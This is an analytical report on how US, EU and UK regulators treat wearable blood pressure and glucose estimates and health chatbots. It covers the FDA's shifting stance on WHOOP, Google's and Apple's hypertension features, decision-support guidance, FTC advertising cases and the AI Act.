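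The FDA's position conflicted with that of Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, whose department includes the agency. Kennedy had told Congress in June that he wanted all Americans to use wearables. *Blood Pressure Rising* (2025), by the lawyers Gonzalez, Petrikovsky and Newberger, recounts his statement and calls the FDA's approach to WHOOP aggressive. FDA Law Blog's *HHS Divided* (2025) also pointed out the apparent disconnect between Kennedy's statements and the FDA's warnings.

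The FDA had cleared the first wearable blood pressure monitor only days before it wrote to WHOOP, according to Covington (2025). It had a reason to require clearance from WHOOP too, because companies would have less incentive to seek clearance if WHOOP could sell a similar measurement without it.

### The policy of January 2026

The FDA reversed much of its position on 6 January 2026. Under the FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), a product that uses a non-invasive sensor to estimate blood pressure, oxygen saturation, blood glucose or heart-rate variability may count as a wellness product. Its maker must intend these outputs solely for wellness, and the product must meet six conditions:

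- It is non-invasive and not implanted.
- It uses no technology that could endanger people without specific regulatory controls.
- Its maker does not intend it for diagnosing, curing, mitigating, preventing or treating disease.
- Its maker does not intend it to replace a device that the FDA has authorised.
- Its claims, functions and outputs do not prompt or guide specific clinical action or medical management.
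- It shows no values that mimic clinical ones, unless the maker's tests or published research, for example, have validated them.

The product may show values, ranges and trends, and relate them to sleep, activity, stress or recovery. It may also notify the user that an evaluation by a health professional could help if a reading falls outside the range suitable for wellness use. But the notification must not:

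- name a disease or medical condition
- describe the reading as abnormal, pathological or diagnostic
- include a clinical threshold, diagnosis or treatment recommendation
- provide ongoing alerts or monitoring intended to manage a disease

Claiming to be "medical grade" also disqualifies a product. WHOOP had advertised "medical-grade" insights, so its original marketing would probably have failed under the new policy too.

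One of the FDA's examples is a wristband that reports sleep, pulse and blood pressure to help users assess their activity and recovery. The FDA would treat it as a wellness product if the maker had validated the blood pressure values. The example closely resembles WHOOP's product.

The policy is stricter about glucose sensors that enter the skin. A microneedle patch does not qualify, even if the maker sells it only to people without diabetes or prediabetes who want to learn how food affects them. An optical glucose estimate could qualify in principle, but the FDA noted in an earlier warning, *Do Not Use Smartwatches or Smart Rings to Measure Blood Glucose*, that it had authorised no watch or ring to estimate glucose on its own.

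The FDA sets no minimum accuracy for validation, and the maker's own tests can be enough. The validation condition also applies only to values that resemble clinical ones, so a watch that displays "128 over 82" would need validation, but one that displays an upward arrow might not.

Covington warns that the policy introduces ambiguities, and the text contains at least one. The FDA still allows some wellness claims that mention a disease, for example that physical activity may help reduce the risk of high blood pressure. But it also lists references to specific diseases as something that disqualifies a product. The FDA probably intends this restriction for products that measure the body, but the wording does not limit it to them.

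In July 2025 the FDA told WHOOP that providing blood pressure estimates "is not a low-risk function". Six months later it accepted that some products that estimate blood pressure could be low-risk, but its guidance cites no new evidence on their accuracy or harms. The change therefore seems to reflect a greater willingness to accept risk rather than a finding that the devices work. The FDA cautions that a product covered by the policy has not necessarily been shown to be safe or effective.

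The WHOOP case ended on 17 June 2026, when the FDA told the company in a close-out letter, *WHOOP, Inc* (2026), that it did not intend to enforce the device rules against Blood Pressure Insights "as modified". The agency based this decision on WHOOP's changes to the product and its labelling, and on the new policy. It did not describe the changes or endorse the accuracy of the estimates, and the decision covers no other WHOOP product.

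WHOOP stands by that accuracy. According to SGB Media, it trained its model on more than 32,000 sleep sessions from over 11,000 members and then checked the results against clinical readings.

The January policy appears to remain in force, unrevised. In February 2026, however, the FDA's website still carried the September warning unchanged, so a consumer looking for advice could have found the old position, which placed wearables that estimate blood pressure outside the wellness policy.

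### Google's trend and Apple's alert

Google's Blood Pressure Trends shows how a company can market a feature close to a regulatory boundary. It became available on Pixel Watches on 24 September 2026 (Weaver, 2026, *Our new health and safety tools are live*). The watch records pulse and movement throughout the month, and a model uses them to estimate whether the wearer's blood pressure is trending higher, which is reported in a monthly summary. Wearers do not need to calibrate the watch with a cuff, but they cannot take a reading on demand (Mehta, 2026, *Your Pixel Watch now flags your risk of hypertension and diabetes*).

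*Track subtle changes in your body with Health Guardian features* (Thng, 2026) presents Google's case for the feature. Six in ten people do not realise when their blood pressure has risen, and a persistent rise can damage the heart and kidneys. The feature is meant to help users notice a rise early, so they can change their habits, check with a home monitor or consult a professional.

In the footnotes to the same announcement, however, Google says the feature is for general wellness only and is "not a prescreener for hypertension". The company also says that users should not replace a blood pressure monitor with it or use it to adjust medicines, and that it is not for people who are pregnant.

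These descriptions are hard to reconcile. A feature that looks for persistently higher blood pressure in people who may not know they have it is much like a screening test, and the FDA regulates products intended for screening as medical devices. Google could reply that the feature only shows a trend and leaves the diagnosis to a doctor, who would measure blood pressure with a cuff. That reading of the FDA's conditions is reasonable, but a user may not see the difference.

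Mehta, for example, writes in a headline that the watch "flags your risk of hypertension and diabetes". Google itself promises shoppers a monthly "reading of your blood pressure trends". In Japan and Mexico, the company calls the feature "Vascular Stress" without explaining why. That name sounds less like a medical measurement and is a less familiar term for what the watch estimates.

Apple took the other route with its hypertension notifications, testing them in a study designed to support applications to regulators around the world, according to Apple (2025). The table compares the two.

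| | Google's Blood Pressure Trends | Apple's hypertension notifications |
|---|---|---|
| US status | Wellness feature, not cleared | Cleared medical device |
| Output | Monthly summary of a trend | Alert about possible hypertension |
| Accuracy figures | None in the launch announcement | Sensitivity 41.2%, specificity 92.3% |
| Suggested next step | Change habits, use a home monitor or consult a professional | Measure with a cuff for seven days and consult a doctor |

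Apple's feature misses more than half of undiagnosed cases, even though it was cleared. But the published figures allowed independent researchers to calculate how often its alerts would be wrong and how little the absence of an alert would reduce the chance that a user has the condition. Google's launch announcement did not include enough information to do the same for its feature. Google says it validated the feature in a diverse group of people and in a Fitbit study. The feature may be at least as accurate as Apple's, but buyers have less information about its accuracy.

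Apple can also name hypertension to users and tell them how to check for it, because its feature is a cleared device. Google would risk its wellness status if its monthly summary did the same.

### When a chatbot interprets the reading

A company can check the wording of a fixed notification against the FDA's conditions before it releases the product, but it cannot check every answer a chatbot will give. Suppose a Pixel Watch shows a rising trend, and the owner asks Google's Health Coach whether she has hypertension. If the coach replies that she probably does and should ask about medication, it names a disease and recommends medical action. The FDA considers a product's functions as well as its labels, so this answer could undermine the disclaimer in the announcement.

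The FDA issued companion guidance on software that supports medical decisions, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). It applies to software for health professionals. Under the text reproduced in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), such software is not a device if it meets four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or signals or patterns from sensors.
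- It works with medical information, such as a diagnosis, a symptom or a test result.
- It supports the professional's judgement without replacing it.
- It shows the basis for its recommendations, so that the professional can review them independently.

The first condition separates a single result from a continuous record. Suppose the woman with the Garmin watch has a doctor who uses an AI model to suggest next steps for her prediabetes. The model could meet all four conditions if it used her HbA1c of 6.1%, but it would fail the first if it analysed readings from a continuous glucose monitor, because the FDA treats repeated measurements as a pattern. The boundary is not exact, since one of the FDA's examples of software that can be exempt from regulation uses a lung patient's average daily steps to suggest follow-up options to a doctor.

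A consumer chatbot cannot use this exemption, because the FDA states that software that supports or gives recommendations to patients or caregivers, rather than professionals, meets the definition of a device. A patient usually has less to check a recommendation against than a doctor, who can compare it with the guidelines and her own knowledge of the patient. The FDA warns that even professionals can rely too much on an automated suggestion, especially in an emergency.

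The FDA's other policies narrow its statement about patients, which on its own could cover every connected health assistant. Software that only encourages a healthy lifestyle falls outside the legal definition of a medical device. The FDA also chooses not to enforce the rules against some low-risk tools that help patients manage a condition. And it assesses each function of a product separately, so ChatGPT's suggestion of a brisk walk could pose no regulatory problem even if its interpretation of a heart rhythm did.

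Under the guidance, software that analyses ECG traces to detect atrial fibrillation is clearly a medical device, as is software that calculates an insulin dose for a diabetic patient. Software that explains what HbA1c means is much less likely to count as one. The common question of whether a rise in resting heart rate is anything to worry about falls between these cases, and neither of the FDA's guidance documents has a rule specifically for general-purpose chatbots that answer it.

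OpenAI and Anthropic say their products are not for clinical assessment. Such a statement is evidence of intended use, and it probably carries more weight for a general-purpose chatbot than for a band made to measure the body. But a disclaimer alone does not determine intended use, as WHOOP's case shows. It is weakest when the company promotes the use it disclaims. OpenAI, for example, launched ChatGPT Health with Simo's story of how ChatGPT had flagged a risky prescription. The FDA could treat stories like this as evidence that OpenAI intends people to use the product for treatment decisions.

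A disclaimer also does not make an answer safer. If a chatbot tells someone with ketoacidosis to wait two days, the medical risk is the same whether or not the company intended the answer as medical advice.

Marty Makary, then the FDA commissioner, presented the decision-support guidance as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". Covington (2026) considers it less radical than he suggests because it keeps many existing policies. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) describes the treatment of recommendations to professionals as perhaps the most substantive change, and as a bit confusing. The FDA now does not intend to enforce the rules when otherwise exempt software gives a doctor a single recommendation, provided only one option is clinically appropriate. The FDA reissued the guidance on 29 January with a minor correction. None of these changes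 gave chatbots for patients an exemption of their own.

### What companies must prove in advertisements

A wellness product that avoids the FDA's device rules must still comply with advertising law. The FTC requires companies to have "competent and reliable scientific evidence" for health claims before making them. In 2022 guidance, it explained that claims of a health benefit generally need randomised controlled trials in humans. A claim that a watch measures something accurately needs a different test, such as a comparison with an established instrument.

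The evidence must match the claim. Data showing that a watch estimates blood pressure within a few points of a cuff's reading can support a claim about accuracy, but not a claim that the watch prevents strokes. The FTC also considers the overall impression an advertisement makes, so a footnote usually can't correct a misleading headline by contradicting it.

In 2016, the FTC applied these rules in an action against Aura Labs, which sold an app called Instant Blood Pressure for about $4 to $5. Users covered the phone's camera with a finger and held the phone against the chest. The FTC alleged that Aura had falsely claimed the readings were as accurate as those from a cuff. A study of 85 people had found that the app missed nearly four in five of those with high readings. The settlement barred Aura from making such claims without proper evidence.

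The order included a judgment of almost $600,000, roughly what the app had earned, but the FTC suspended the judgment because the company could not pay. By then many people had bought the app and might have relied on it. Advertising law can stop a false claim, but usually only after the product has reached the public, whereas clearance requires evidence before then.

### The European Union and the United Kingdom

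The EU's Medical Device Regulation has applied since 26 May 2021, although makers of some older devices have until the end of 2027 or 2028 to comply, depending on the risk class. Here too, whether a product is a medical device depends on the maker's intended purpose, as shown by labels, instructions and advertising. Medical purposes include monitoring and predicting disease as well as diagnosing it. The regulation does not cover software for lifestyle and well-being.

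The EU's highest court applied the same basic test in 2012 under an earlier law. In a case about equipment that recorded brain activity, it held that a product that measures a bodily process is a medical device only if its maker intends a medical use. The court gave the example of sports equipment that measures how organs function without any medical purpose. A heart-rate monitor for runners fits that description, but a wristband that checks for signs of hypertension fits it less easily.

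In the EU, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment normally falls into at least class IIa. An independent organisation called a notified body must assess it before the maker can apply the CE mark and sell the software. The EU has no equivalent of the FDA policy listing when a blood pressure estimate may count as wellness.

The EU route is sometimes faster than the American one. Google's Health Guardian features include Breathing Emergency Detection, which can call the emergency services if the wearer's blood oxygen falls dangerously low and they do not respond. Thng notes that the feature has a CE mark and is available in some European countries, but the FDA has neither cleared nor evaluated it. In Europe, the package therefore combines a regulated medical feature with a blood pressure feature that Google describes as wellness.

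The AI Act adds requirements for high-risk AI, including risk management, suitable data, technical documentation, human oversight and accuracy. AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if a notified body must assess the device. If a company successfully presents its AI feature as a wellness feature, the device regulation doesn't apply and the feature isn't high-risk on this ground.

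These duties have not yet begun for medical devices. They were due to start on 2 August 2027, but the European Parliament and Council agreed in May 2026 to postpone them to 2 August 2028. The Commission also proposed in December 2025 that most high-risk requirements should no longer apply directly to medical devices, and that device rules should address AI instead.

The act separately classes systems for triaging emergency patients as high-risk, though the rules for them have been postponed to 2 December 2027. This category seems aimed at emergency services, so it may not cover a consumer chatbot that tells someone whether to go to hospital.

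Great Britain applies the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which derive from older EU law. Whether they cover a product also depends on its intended purpose. Northern Ireland follows the EU regulation. Much software falls into a lower class in Great Britain than in the EU, so makers can more often certify their own products, although the government has planned stricter classes. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) enforces the device rules, and the Advertising Standards Authority requires companies to hold evidence for health claims in advertisements.

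| | United States | European Union | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| What separates a device from a wellness product | Intended use, with a detailed policy for wellness readings | Intended purpose | Intended purpose |
| Who assesses a moderate-risk medical feature before sale | FDA | Notified body | Approved body, or the maker itself for much low-class software |
| Extra rules for AI in medical devices | No general AI law; FDA device rules apply | AI Act duties due from 2 August 2028 | No general AI law; device rules apply |

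According to a UK research briefing quoted by Boxall, consumer devices outside medical regulation may face less scrutiny of their safety, security and effects on health inequity. Health inequity is a concern with optical sensors because a maker that tests them mostly on young, healthy people may not discover that their estimates are less accurate for others.

### How strict should the rules be?

Supporters of lighter rules argue that an imperfect measurement may be better than none. Hypertension often has no symptoms, and many people rarely have their blood pressure checked. The usual alternative has flaws too. AMA's *What doctors should know about continuous BP measurement devices* reports that poor measurement has persisted despite efforts to train clinicians. Even a wristband that gives only a rough estimate can benefit someone if it prompts her to use a cuff for the first time in years.

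Developers can update a model every few months, while a study like the one behind Apple's hypertension alert takes time and money. The WHOOP dispute lasted 11 months from the warning to the close-out letter, and a smaller company might have withdrawn the feature or failed in that time. Lighter rules can reduce the advantage that the largest companies have because they can afford such studies.

Supporters also consider these features low-risk because they lead mostly to harmless actions. A user who sees their blood pressure trending higher may walk more, drink less alcohol or buy a cuff. Engadget writes in *Google's newest Pixel Watch feature can monitor your blood pressure* that people will probably listen to the advice despite the disclaimers, and hopes they will make healthy changes.

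The low-risk argument is stronger for false alarms than for missed cases. Cuff readings can correct a false alarm within a week, but a user who sees a reassuring trend has no obvious reason to get a cuff. In the FDA's example, falsely low readings at home could lead a doctor to discount a correct high reading. This harm is plausible, but the FDA did not report how often it happens or identify a WHOOP user it had happened to.

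Critics also object that nobody has established how accurate many of these products are. *Validation of a popular consumer-grade cuffless blood pressure device* (2025) notes that wearable monitors could reach very large numbers of people, but "their accuracy remains undetermined". The study compared one popular device with a medical-grade monitor over 24 hours in only 31 people. Studies of this size can reveal a large error, but they provide little evidence of how a device performs across age groups, skin tones and illnesses.

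The Aura case is a real example of this concern, since many people bought a product with poor accuracy. But the app used a phone's camera and is more than ten years old, so its failure is weak evidence about today's watches. It is better evidence that the public cannot tell from a plausible number whether a measurement is accurate.

Disclaimers do not solve this problem if people ignore or never see them. The FDA found WHOOP users monitoring their hypertension with a feature the company said was not for medical purposes. Boxall had to look in the small print to learn that Google's features were for wellness and had no medical clearance. These examples do not show what share of users misunderstand what the features are for, and a survey of people who had just read their first blood pressure trend would be more informative. But a policy that relies on intended use has a weakness whenever many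 people use a product for something other than its stated purpose.

Strict rules can also encourage companies to replace recognisable measurements with vaguer scores. A company that needs clearance to show a blood pressure estimate may instead show a "vascular stress" score from the same sensor. Users could not compare that score with a cuff reading, and researchers would find it harder to test. The January policy at least lets companies show recognisable values that they have validated.

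One compromise would be to let companies sell these features as wellness products but require them to publish how they tested each feature, on whom, and how often its results were wrong. This would cost little for a company that has already validated its feature, and it would let independent researchers examine Google's feature as they examined Apple's. Doctors could use the figures to decide how seriously to take a trend that a patient shows them, although most users would ignore the figures, as they do the disclaimers.
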